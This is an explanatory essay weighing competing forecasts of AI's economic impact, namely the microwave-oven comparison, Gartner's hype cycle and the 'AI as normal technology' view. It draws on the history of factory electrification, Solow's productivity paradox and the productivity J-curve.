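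### What the tool lacks

The microwave's limits were physical, so newer models browned a steak no better than old ones, and an oven bought in 1985 never improved. Manufacturers did add other heat sources, as Marche points out, but then the added grill did the browning, and most homes already had one.

AI companies release better models every few months, and subscribers get them without buying another appliance. The companies also use their models to help write the software for later ones, whereas microwaves don't help make better microwaves. *Artificial Intelligence is a Microwave* reported a general consensus that AI had "plateaued" because companies had already used up most of the digitised record of human knowledge. That consensus was wrong, as models went on improving through 2026. The blogger Craig Bailey was more careful in *AI is the microwave oven of gourmet cooking*, where he passed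 on the idea that AI won't replace an experienced chef but added, "At least not yet." That qualification undermines most of the comparison, because nobody expects a microwave to replace a chef eventually.

Bender calls talk of future improvement "citations to the future". In the KQED interview *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, she compared it to excusing a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon because a later one will get 50. She is right about purchases, since a hospital that buys a system today should judge it by what it does today. But the claim that AI will replace little is also a forecast, and it should account for improvement, just as a forecast about cars should account for a steady rise in fuel economy.

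The better defence of this view is that AI's improvement may never extend to certain parts of the work. Defenders usually name judgement, taste and responsibility, which would limit AI in different ways.

Bender and Hanna argue that a language model only captures which pieces of words go with which other pieces. People interpret language by guessing at the mind behind it, so they imagine a mind behind a chatbot's text too. In *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of their book, Bender and Hanna call this the "parlor trick" on which the current wave of hype depends. They also argue that medical diagnosis, tutoring and legal representation depend on the thought behind the words and on the relationships the words help to build.

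Even if Bender and Hanna are right that there is no mind behind the text, AI may still do a task well. They note that calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, and no one thinks a calculator understands numbers. The lack of a mind matters more when the value of the work depends on who does it and how, rather than only on the result. A program that passes its tests is useful whoever wrote it, but a pupil may need a relationship with a teacher who knows and cares about her, which a better model can't supply. The objection is therefore strong for some of the work of teachers, nurses and therapists, but much weaker for preparing tax returns.

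Marche describes grilled-cheese writing as "the kind that only humans can create". If that is the definition, AI will never produce any, however good it becomes, but the category may keep shrinking. His better point is that readers stop being impressed by whatever a machine can do. A student who spelled "onomatopoeia" correctly might once have stood out, but by the 2000s correct spelling showed only that she had a spell-checker. If readers keep shifting their admiration to whatever is still handmade, human writers could keep an audience even if AI wrote as well as they did. This would protect novelists and essayists more than people who write product manuals.

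Responsibility is the limit that better models do least to remove. Doctors and accountants have to answer for the documents they sign, so they have a reason to check them. If a better model cut useless drafts of the one-hour report from one in four to one in fifty, the expected time would fall from 37 minutes to about 23, including 20 minutes of checking. Even a flawless model couldn't bring the total below 22 minutes as long as somebody checked every draft. This limit is a little like the boiling point of water in a microwave, except that people set it. If law and custom allowed, they could check only a sample of the drafts or let another system check them.

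### Everywhere, but replacing little

Defenders can also reply that a good tool may stay marginal because people look down on it or distrust it. Early critics of the microwave thought it seemed like cheating, according to pjcorreia in *Finally, a post that isn't about AI*. People say much the same about writing with AI. *Reconsidering the microwave* gives the reply some support, as it found few chefs or home cooks who celebrate the oven, although most kitchens have one. But neither low status nor safety fears, many of which proved unfounded, did much to stop households or restaurants using it. Distrust of AI has a firmer basis, because AI does give false answers, but that is a reason to check its work or avoid some uses, and the distrust should weaken if errors become rarer.

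The microwave view also assumes that the person who judges the quality of the work decides whether to use the tool. This is usually true at home, where the person choosing between the microwave and the stove also eats the dinner. But at work, an employer may choose the cheaper method while customers put up with the result. In his exchange with Cornaby, mrudokas asked how many people would settle for fast food instead of real food, and pointed out that image generators were already hurting artists' livelihoods.

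Bender and Hanna disagree with Marche, who wrote in 2024 that "nobody is being replaced". They argue that AI won't take people's jobs but will make those jobs a lot worse, and that it has already drastically reduced openings for graphic designers, video game artists and journalists. They say the tools can't do these jobs adequately but work well enough for employers to cut careers short and rehire people at a fraction of their old pay to fix the output. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly because they would be paid much less to rewrite a chatbot's script than to write an original one.

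Bender and Hanna expect the same in public services, where they think the powerful will keep human professionals and everyone else will get a poor imitation. They cite Greg Corrado, Google's head of health AI, who promoted the company's medical model but said he wouldn't want it used in his own family's care. However, they dispute some claims that AI is behind job losses. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Working 9 to Hype* (2026), they argue that technology executives who attribute layoffs to AI are distracting from discrimination and the shift to insecure work.

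The comparison is also weak because generative AI is probably a general-purpose technology and the microwave is not. The microwave reached nearly every kitchen, but the inventions that followed, such as popcorn bags and browning trays, were nearly all about food. A technology used in most industries can matter a great deal even if it does only a modest part of each job, especially if it leads to further inventions.

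Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that predicting protein shapes, playing chess and translating are jobs for separate, purpose-built systems, and that grouping them under the name "AI" creates the illusion of a single flexible technology. This is a fair objection to sweeping statements about AI, but it has less force against generative AI, where one model can draft a letter, translate it and write a computer program. A general-purpose technology can also work through many separate devices, as electricity does in light bulbs and factory motors.

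### The weak form and the strong form

The microwave comparison contains two claims, and the weaker one is that promoters exaggerate. The user experience designer Scott Jenson makes this point in *Hype is a Business Tool* (2025). He found that AI tools often performed far worse than promised, but he said explicitly that the technology isn't doomed and can do impressive things. There is plenty of evidence for the weaker claim, and someone who uses AI every day can accept it.

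In its strong form, this view holds that AI will stay marginal, with nearly everyone using it for a small part of their work. *It's just a tool*, an August 2026 issue of the newsletter Complex Machinery, comes close. It predicts that generative AI will go down in history as a humble tool and a fad, though it allows that AI could "maybe" become a big deal. It argues that software development is the only legitimate use large enough to justify the investment, and that the real gains there go mainly to experienced professionals. Part of its argument is about returns on investment, which could be poor even if people came to use AI for most of their work.

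Bender and Hanna hold the weak form and reject much of the strong one. They think AI can't do what its sellers promise, but they expect it to spread and do damage unless people resist it. They also warn that its residue will be "sticky" after the bubble. In November 2026 Bender was still urging regulators to look at present harms to workers, education, healthcare and the environment, according to KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026). Green (2026) goes further in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, arguing that hype would be a problem even if it described AI accurately, because it concentrates power and resources in the industry. Evidence that AI works better than critics expected would count against the strong form but not against Green's argument.

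The microwave's history suggests that depth of use is a better test of the strong form of this view than adoption or test scores. Long after most homes had a microwave, owners still used it for about a quarter of their home meals, or slightly less. High adoption of AI can't disprove the strong form, which predicts it. High test scores can't disprove it on their own either, because defenders expect responsibility and trust to hold AI back even where it is able.

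The strong form of this view would be false if, in several occupations outside software, AI's share of its users' work rose well above a quarter and kept rising after adoption levelled off. The measure should weight each task by the time it would have taken without AI, because a simple count of uses treats small and large jobs alike. It should count only work that people keep and rely on. Complex Machinery describes employers who order staff to use AI and employees who run up pointless usage to please them, and counting that usage would make AI look more important than it is.

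## The view that disappointment is a stage: Gartner's hype cycle

People who compare AI to the microwave oven see its failures as signs of a lasting limit, while others see them as a phase that most new technologies go through. In August 2024, during a sell-off in technology shares, Fortune (2024) ran an article with the subheading "Don't be afraid of the trough". It cited Kjell Carlsson, a former analyst at the research firm Forrester, who thought knocking generative AI off its pedestal was necessary for the field's long-term health.

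The trough is the middle stage of the hype cycle, a chart that the consultancy Gartner has published since 1995. Gartner now offers more than 130 of these charts, each for a different field of technology.

### The five stages

Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, drew the first hype cycle chart in 1995. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) explained the method in detail. The horizontal axis is a technology's maturity and the vertical axis is its "visibility". As a technology matures, it moves along a curve that rises steeply, plunges, then climbs gently and levels off.

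| Stage | What happens | Adoption by the intended users |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough, demonstration or press release brings publicity, usually before a usable product exists | None |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Press coverage and start-ups multiply, while the first products are expensive and hard to use | Almost none |
| Trough of disillusionment | Early trials fail in public, the press loses interest, and suppliers merge or go out of business | Often well below 5% |
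| Slope of enlightenment | Second- and third-generation products appear, and more firms learn where the technology works | Rises towards 30% |
| Plateau of productivity | The benefits are proven and cautious firms start to buy | About 30% and growing fast |

Linden and Fenn give Bluetooth headsets as an example of a product on the way up. They cost $200 in 2002 because early buyers were paying for the supplier's research, although the chip inside would probably end up costing about $5.

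Technologies cross the curve at different speeds. In 2003 a normal technology took five to eight years, a "fast-track" technology took two to four, and a "long-fuse" technology, such as email, took ten or twenty. Gartner's *2026年代理型AI技术成熟度曲线* (2026), a Chinese-language report on AI agents with an English note on method, gives three to five years as typical and adds that "some fall off along the way".

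### Why Gartner expects a dip

Linden and Fenn write that most technologies follow the curve because "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology". In their account, journalists and buyers get excited about what a technology might do, long before it works. When the first products disappoint, people overreact in the other direction. Meanwhile engineers keep improving the products, and attention eventually returns because the technology has become useful.

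This amounts to adding two curves together, a short wave of excitement and a slower S-curve of real progress:

$$V(t) = H e^{-(t-a)^2/2} + \frac{M}{1 + e^{-(t-b)}}$$

Here $V(t)$ is the technology's visibility in year $t$. The wave of excitement has height $H$ and peaks in year $a$. The visibility supported by real use reaches $M/2$ in year $b$ and eventually reaches $M$.

Suppose, on an invented scale, that excitement peaks at 100 in year 2, while visibility from real use levels off at 60 and reaches half of that in year 8. Total visibility falls to about 15 in year 4 and 4 in year 5, then climbs to 30 in year 8 and 59 in year 12, following Gartner's curve. Suppose a second product gets the same excitement but never becomes useful, so $M$ is zero. Its visibility is 14 in year 4, 1 in year 5, and zero after that.

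In year 4 the two products are almost impossible to tell apart. The fall in excitement is no guide to $M$, which is what a buyer or investor wants to know. Anyone who says a technology will recover because it is in the trough is assuming that $M$ is large.

Fenn herself has described the curve more cautiously than many people who cite it. Marketoonist's *Metaverse Hype Cycle* (2022) quotes her calling it "an observation" about enthusiasm followed by a backlash, which lasts "until somebody gets it right, often Apple", though for some technologies nobody ever does.

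### Amara's law

People often cite the hype cycle together with Amara's law, which holds that we overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Writers usually credit the law to Roy Amara, an American forecaster who led the Institute for the Future. The idea was already circulating in 1965, when the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited "a modern maxim" that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten.

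Amara's law and the hype cycle both predict early overestimates, but they differ on what happens afterwards. Gartner draws the plateau well below the peak, so the technology settles at something more modest than early enthusiasts expected. Under Amara's law, the technology ends up mattering more than people foresaw. The law also has no stages, dip or dates.

The microwave oven fits neither the hype cycle nor Amara's law well. In 1985 Marie Smith predicted that it would replace the stove. That long-run forecast was far too high, whereas under Amara's law it should have been too low. Households didn't go through a trough either, since owners microwaved about the same share of their meals in 2007 as in 1990. Amara's law is plausible for electricity or the internet, but people tend to quote it about technologies they already know became important.

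### How analysts place a technology

Gartner's analysts decide by consensus where a technology belongs on the curve. In the early stages they rely mainly on how much hype it is getting. Later, when there is more evidence, they give more weight to performance and adoption. The same technology can appear at different points on different charts. In 2003, for example, speech recognition was on the slope in call centres but in the trough on desktop computers.

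This procedure leaves the vertical axis without a unit. Gartner called it "visibility" in 2003 and now calls it "expectations", and outsiders can't look up a figure for either. The heights of two technologies can't be compared, because Linden and Fenn put each one on its own scale. A specialised type of wireless network at its peak might get less attention than video on demand did at any stage. The meaning of the height also changes along the curve, from press excitement on the left to something more like real success on the right. An analyst may have good reasons for moving a technology from the peak to the trough, but nobody else can repeat the measurement.

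The evidence in the book Fenn later wrote with her Gartner colleague Mark Raskino doesn't solve this. According to Supply Chain Movement's review, *Mastering the Hype Cycle*, the book included a graph of Amazon's share price. A share price has a unit, but it measures what investors will pay for a company. And anyone choosing Amazon as an example would do so because it recovered from its crash.

### Tests against the record

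Two academic studies have checked Gartner's curve. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined the two theories the curve combines, the wave of expectation and the technology S-curve. They also compared Gartner's reports from successive years to follow individual technologies, and checked its placements of tidal power, gasification (turning fuels such as coal into gas) and solar cells against Google News and other data. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's records for technologies that had gone through the cycle and found the reports inconsistent. They concluded that researchers should keep studying peaks, disappointments and recoveries, though not necessarily with Gartner's model.

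Energy technologies can take decades to mature, so Steinert and Leifer's comparison may have covered only part of a cycle. The studies are therefore stronger evidence against Gartner's placements of technologies on its curve than against the general idea that excitement often comes too early.

The venture capitalist Michael Mullany tested the charts more informally, and his firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "not that well". Machine Learning Times published the opening of his review, which he wrote after finding no others, as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The first chart, from 1995, included object-oriented programming, which is now too common to remark on, and "emergent computing", which disappeared from public view. Speech recognition looked nearly ready in 1995 but took decades longer. Mullany found that few technologies in the charts since 2000 had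 followed a recognisable hype cycle, and that Gartner had failed to spot most of the important technologies early.

A technology may also be missing from a chart because Gartner's editors dropped or renamed it, so Mullany's review is a better test of the charts than of the technologies. But the charts are the main evidence anyone has offered for the curve. Mullany came to think that the typical technology doesn't follow the curve, and that people believe it does because they remember the successes and misremember their earlier predictions.

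### Failures that look like troughs

David Gerard, a blogger, system administrator and critic of cryptocurrency, traces the curve to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick. Fosdick drew a graph on which publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's computing department. He wanted to help readers tell which technologies would flourish and which would fail, and did not assume that publicity leads to success. Gerard thinks Gartner lost this distinction when Fenn adapted the graph in 1995.

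Gerard's main example is Bitcoin, whose promoters used the hype cycle for years to explain why businesses weren't adopting it. They took every disappointment as a sign that the slope of enlightenment was next. He points out that the trough is the worst time to make this argument, because there is no evidence then that the technology will recover.

He is a little unfair to Gartner when he says it admitted only in 2018 that an innovation might never reach the plateau. In 2003, Linden and Fenn had already listed several ways a technology could depart from the curve. Some technologies become "extinct" when a competitor replaces them. "Ghosts" work but attract too few users, and stay in the trough for a long time. "Phoenixes" move repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment. "Fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, skip the peak and the trough.

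These exceptions make the account more realistic but nearly impossible to refute, because a technology that recovers has followed the curve and one that doesn't is classed as a ghost or extinct. The same paper nevertheless states that most technologies will "inevitably" go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment.

The list of ghosts from 2003 shows how hard it is to use these categories in advance. It includes both video on demand and internet terminals (simple machines for getting online), which were in the same place on the curve at the time. Streaming later made video on demand one of the most common ways to watch television, while the internet terminal never caught on.

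### A guide for buyers

Gartner presents the curve mainly as advice about when to buy. A company willing to take large risks may want a technology before it is proven, while a cautious one should wait for others to make the mistakes. Linden and Fenn's central lesson is that companies should not buy a technology just because it is fashionable, or ignore it just because it no longer is. They add that a company choosing between projects needs other tools to compare them.

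This defence is stronger than its critics suggest, because a buyer can often test a technology cheaply. If a trial costs $50,000 and a success is worth $500,000, trials pay for themselves on average if more than one technology in ten works. So a company can sensibly reconsider technologies in the trough even if most of them fail.

But the defence supports much less than people usually use the curve to claim. It gives no reason to expect any particular technology to recover. It also doesn't help anyone who can't run a small trial, such as a supplier that has to spend billions before it sells anything. And "don't follow fashion" is good advice whether or not expectations move in a standard pattern.

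### Generative AI on the curve

In 2003 Linden and Fenn used AI as an example of a technology that doesn't follow the usual curve. They called it both a phoenix and a long-fuse technology that inspired "a science-fiction-style fascination" far ahead of what it could do. Expert systems, 1980s programs that applied rules written by human specialists, were among the AI technologies that had shrunk to niche uses.

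Generative AI was at the top of Gartner's chart in 2023 and close to the edge of the trough a year later, according to THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024). In a June 2024 report quoted in 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*, Gartner said that in most cases generative AI had "yet to deliver its anticipated business value". By August 2025 it was in the trough, as the chart reproduced in BigDATAwire (2025) shows. In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, an analyst attributes the speed of AI's progress along the curve partly to the amount of investment.

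On the same chart, Gartner (2025) put AI agents at the peak. Most of today's agents are generative models with tools attached, so Gartner had placed two uses of much the same technology at different stages, one at the peak and the other in the trough. This was possible because companies had begun to sell their most impressive new products as "agents", which left "generative AI" to cover mostly the chatbots and pilot projects of the previous two years.

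Cloud AI services, which let companies rent AI over the internet, had already moved backwards on the hype cycle for a similar reason. THE Journal reports that they were on the slope of enlightenment in 2023 and at the bottom of the trough in 2024. Gartner attributed this to the many new generative services that had joined the category, bringing problems with capacity, reliability and cost.

In the first half of 2026, Gartner published one chart for generative AI and another for agentic AI. None of the 30 technologies on the generative AI chart had reached the plateau, according to Digital Today, which relayed The Register's account. Coding assistants, image and video generators and summarising tools were climbing the slope. Gartner expected most companies building their own customised models to give up because of cost and complexity. Agents were at the peak of the agentic AI chart, described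 in Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, although only 17% of organisations had deployed any.

The latest general AI chart dates from October 2026. In its summary, Gartner (2026) focuses on control rather than on where generative AI stands. It says that companies used to worry about whether the models were capable enough, and now worry about whether applications are reliable and worth the money. It names "AI observability", meaning tools that detect when a system has failed silently or given a plausible wrong answer, as one of the year's most important developments. Gartner also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or weak risk controls.

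### What "trough" meant

Spending on AI stayed high while Gartner was reporting disillusionment. Gartner forecast that the world would spend $2.7 trillion on AI in 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*). That implies about $1.8 trillion in 2025, the year generative AI reached the trough. Much of this went on chips, servers and other infrastructure, so it reflects the expectations of AI companies and their suppliers more than the opinions of ordinary customers. But Gartner's *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI* also described adoption of AI as continuing steadily.

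Most signs of the trough that Linden and Fenn described in 2003 were missing. Press interest hadn't faded, investors couldn't buy into the main suppliers cheaply, and use was far above 5%. The 2026 chart for generative AI also doesn't match the 2003 description, this time at the plateau. Digital Today reports that more than half of the target markets had already adopted foundation models, the large general models behind products like ChatGPT. On the 2003 scale the plateau begins at about 30%, so these models should have been on it.

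Disappointment among companies that had bought AI did fit the hype cycle. In October 2026, according to Moore (2026), just 3% of organisations said they had hit their productivity and savings goals for AI. That result depends on the goals as much as on the technology. A company that hoped to cut costs by 30% and managed 10% has missed its goal, as has one that saved nothing, even though the first company has a useful tool and was wrong only in its forecast.

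So in 2025 and 2026 "trough" meant that many corporate buyers were getting less from generative AI than they had planned. It did not mean that use or sales were falling or that the models had stopped improving, and it was not evidence that an upswing was due.

The reasons for the disappointment are more informative than the position on the curve. According to BigDATAwire, Gartner found that only 43% of organisations considered their data ready for AI, and that fewer than half had formal policies for managing it. Many also lacked the skills. If these are the real obstacles, companies may get much more out of AI once they deal with them, but that depends on what they do, not on how long they have been disappointed.

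Reaching the plateau would not show how much change AI will bring, because Linden and Fenn define the plateau by adoption, with a threshold of 30%. The microwave oven had reached that threshold by 1984, but it never replaced the stove.

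## The view that AI will follow electricity and computers: large effects, slowly

People who expect AI to have large effects slowly usually have electric motors in American factories in mind. For almost forty years the motors made little difference to productivity, and then output per hour in manufacturing grew by 72% in ten years. The microwave oven, by contrast, still had only a small role in American cooking long after most homes had one.

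Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made the comparison between computers and electricity famous in a short 1990 paper, when computers seemed to be doing as little for productivity as the early power stations had. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of the paper, the microprocessor was about twenty years old in 1990, roughly the age of the first power stations in 1900. In 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting. History News Network, which retells David's argument, says a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. The large gains came over the next thirty years.

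### One motor for the whole factory

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used the engineering journals of the time to reconstruct how factories switched from steam to electric power. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned iron or steel shafts hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, so the machines stood in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required. All the shafts turned all day even if hardly any machines were running, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke, the whole factory could stop.

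Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machines in 1883. At first they usually replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Printers liked the motor's steady speed, and small workshops saved money because small steam engines wasted a lot of coal. But work on the factory floor went on as before.

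From the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which engineers called group drive. Managers could then shut down one department while the others kept working. Coal use typically fell by 20% to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so these savings cut total costs by at most about 0.75%.

The big gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. This looked wasteful because it often required five to seven times as much motor capacity. Each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, while a shared motor only had to handle the average load of its group. But managers could now arrange machines in the order of the work and move them when the work changed. Roofs no longer had to hold up heavy shafting, so builders could make them lighter, and cranes could travel through the space where the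 belts had been.

In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker, who had collected manufacturers' reports, told fellow engineers that electric driving often raised output by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These figures may be too high, because they came from satisfied customers and he presented them to electrical enthusiasts. Even a 10% gain would have been more than ten times the saving on coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

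The national figures come from Devine's earlier report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982). In the last two columns, the 1879 level equals 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving factory machines | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
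| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

*Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) gives slightly higher shares, 10% in 1900 and 80% in 1930, but a similar rise. Output per hour grew by between 1.1% and 1.4% a year in each decade from 1889 to 1919, while electricity went from almost nothing to more than half of factory power. In the 1920s, output per hour grew by 5.6% a year. Nearly all of electrification's effect on productivity therefore came after electricity already supplied more than half of factory power.

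The last column helps explain the delay. Output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then began to rise. David attributed part of the fall to factories that added motors but kept their old shafts and engines as idle capacity.

### Why factories took forty years

Most factory owners had sound reasons to delay switching to electricity, because a steam-powered plant that still worked was not worth scrapping. Ignorance was a lesser problem, since the engineer H. C. Spaulding was already urging manufacturers in 1891 to use electricity to distribute power inside the factory instead of just turning the old shafts with it. The best electric factories appeared first in industries such as tobacco and transport equipment, where demand was growing fast and companies were putting up new buildings anyway. Elsewhere, owners waited for the old buildings to wear out.

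The country also lacked people who knew how to design the new factories. Architects and electrical engineers worked out the designs one site at a time. They often changed employers and took their knowledge with them, so each company had less reason to pay for what they learned. After about 1914, electricity from public utilities finally became cheap enough to persuade companies to switch.

A company could buy a motor in a week, but the complementary investment in new buildings, layouts and trained engineers took far longer.

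David also estimated how much of the 1920s surge came from electricity. Manufacturing productivity, this time measured per unit of all inputs, grew about five percentage points a year faster in 1919–29 than in the decade before. By comparing industries, he linked about half of the acceleration to the growth of electric motor capacity. This may overstate the motors' effect, since the industries with the most new motors were often already building new plants to meet rising demand.

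Motors were probably necessary for the surge, because managers could not have rearranged factories so freely around a steam engine, but they weren't the only cause. Companies and labour markets were changing in the same years. Devine cites the historian Alfred Chandler, who dated the maturity of the large company run by salaried managers to the period after the First World War. In the early 1920s the Ford Motor Company cut the time from ore in the mine to finished car from 14 days to 3.4, partly by running its own mines, ships and railways.

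### Solow's paradox

In July 1987 the American economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour had grown by around 1.5% a year since 1973, about half the rate of the previous quarter-century, even though companies were spending heavily on computers. Economists called this Solow's paradox.

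Growth in American output per hour rose to nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, then returned to about 1.5%. This faster growth began five years after David's paper, so the paper looked like a successful prediction.

Economists disagreed about how much of the late-1990s speed-up in productivity growth came from computers. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, at the Federal Reserve, attributed about two-thirds of it to making and using information technology. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University thought most of the lasting gain was in making computers and other durable goods, and that the economic boom had temporarily raised productivity in other industries. In 2001 the McKinsey Global Institute traced nearly all of the speed-up to six industries. One was retailing, where Walmart had reorganised its stores and warehouses and its rivals had to copy it.

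McKinsey's account of retailing fits the factory story well. Other retailers could buy the same computers as Walmart, and they gained when they also changed how they ran their shops. But the comparison with electricity is weaker on the size of the gains. Output per hour in manufacturing grew by an average of 3.1% a year from 1919 to 1953, while the computer surge lasted less than ten years. Part of the original paradox also arose because computers made up only a small part of companies' equipment in 1987, so even very profitable computers could not have raised national productivity much.

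### The productivity J-curve

Another possible reason for the delay is that the statistics leave out some of what companies produce. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes this gap in national accounts. If a company builds a machine for its own use, statisticians count the machine as output. If its staff spend a year redesigning how the company works, they have also made something valuable, but the accounts mostly record their wages as a cost. Measured productivity therefore looks too low while companies are reorganising. Later, output rises without any visible increase in equipment or staff, and productivity growth looks too high. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, like a letter J.

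A simplified version of the argument is:

$$g_{\text{measured}} = g_{\text{true}} - \frac{\Delta N}{Y} + \frac{r \, \Delta H}{Y}$$

Here $g$ is growth in output per unit of all inputs, and $Y$ is the firm's initial output. $\Delta N$ is the change in the hidden investment the firm makes each year, and $\Delta H$ is the change in the hidden capital it has finished and put to use. The rate $r$ is the annual return that capital must earn to cover interest and wear.

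Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing goods and instead redesign jobs, clean up records and train their colleagues to reorganise the firm. Their work is worth the $1 million a year that the firm loses in sales. In the third year all 100 produce goods again, and the firm makes 15% more than before.

| Period | Measured output per year | Hidden investment per year | Measured output per worker |
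|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0 million | none | $100,000 |
| Years 1 and 2 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 |
| Year 3 onwards | $11.5 million | none | $115,000 |

Measured output per worker falls by 10% in the first year, although the firm still produces as much value as before. In the third year it jumps by 28%. Much of that jump comes from the ten workers returning, and part of the rest is a return on the $2 million the firm spent. If this hidden capital has to earn 20% a year, it accounts for $400,000, or 4% of the original output. The true gain in efficiency is then 11%, but the measured gain is 15% because the statistics leave out the $2 million.

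The firm gives up $2 million in sales and then gains $1.5 million a year, so it needs 16 months of higher output to make up the loss. At the end of the second year, though, its accounts look exactly like those of a firm whose reorganisation achieved nothing. The J-curve predicts a dip in productivity for a useful technology, but a useless one that kept a tenth of the staff busy would also cause a dip. As with Gartner's trough, nobody can tell from the dip alone whether productivity will rise afterwards.

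Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore estimated the hidden investment from other data, largely from how much more investors pay for companies than their recorded assets are worth. After adjusting for investment connected with computer hardware and software, they found that American output per unit of all inputs combined was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official measures showed. If the gap built up evenly over forty years, official figures understated growth by a little under 0.4 percentage points a year, much less than the slowdown after 1973. The method also depends on share prices being roughly right, so a stock market bubble would make the hidden investment look bigger than it was.

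### AI as a normal technology

The best-known version of this view for AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet, so the word does not mean minor. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, stresses that they group AI with these technologies. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent and escape human control. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they present this as the median outcome, without giving probabilities.

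Their argument depends on separating four stages that people often confuse. Invention means new AI methods and models. Innovation means products built on them. Adoption means people and firms deciding to use those products, and diffusion means their wider spread through a whole industry. Jotwell, a journal of scholarly reviews, gives an example from law. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool throughout their work is diffusion.

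The essay argues that each stage has its own speed limit. A laboratory can release a better model without outside approval, but a law firm has to decide who checks the tool's answers and how to bill for work that now takes minutes, and find out what its insurer and regulator will accept. Fast progress in models therefore doesn't guarantee that law firms will change quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan adds that there is a big gap even between models and products, because tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful.

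The economic record up to spring 2026 fitted this view. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* (2026), Thompson accepted their argument about slow effects on jobs because American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But we would expect the same record if the microwave view were right, or if rapid change were a year or two away. The record is therefore good evidence against forecasts of immediate upheaval, but poor evidence about the 2030s.

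In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani as they launched STABL, a non-profit research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still hold that the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI. Their four main theses include no estimate of how many years this will take.

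Kapoor and colleagues place themselves on a chart that shows how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many heads of AI companies are high on the first axis and low on the second, while those who want to protect existing professions and rules from AI are the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues claim to be high on both. In their example, medicine, believers in superintelligence expect it to cure nearly all diseases soon. Sceptics answer that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the trials, but ask whether trials have to take so long, for instance whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing.

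If trials, licences and office routines set the pace of AI adoption, people can speed it up or slow it down. Kapoor and colleagues themselves criticise bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Electrification was delayed by forty years partly because buildings last a long time, which nobody could do much about, but lawmakers can repeal a ban on AI legal advice.

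### Reasons the delay could be shorter

Critics of the slow view point out that AI needs much less new equipment at the user's end than electricity did. A factory owner in 1890 needed wiring, motors and often a generator. According to Devine, manufacturers generated the electricity for 60% to 70% of factory motor capacity themselves between 1899 and 1909. People use AI over the internet, on computers and phones they already own, and a company can give it to every employee in a day.

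This is a good reason to expect fast adoption, but it is less relevant to the later stages. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor was attractive in the 1880s for much the same reason, since the rest of the factory could stay as it was, but it brought little benefit. Giving every employee a chatbot and changing nothing else may be the modern equivalent. David also listed reasons why computers might take effect more slowly than dynamos, and one of them applies strongly to AI. An old factory eventually had to be rebuilt, and its owner could then choose a better design, but a company's records and procedures are expensive to replace and never physically wear out, so a badly organised claims department can continue indefinitely.

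This reply is weakest for new companies. The best electric factories appeared first where firms were building from scratch, and a company founded today can organise itself around AI from the start, without waiting for a building to wear out. But it still needs customers, staff and often a licence, which take years to acquire in fields such as medicine or banking. So the delay may be much shorter in industries that are easy to enter.

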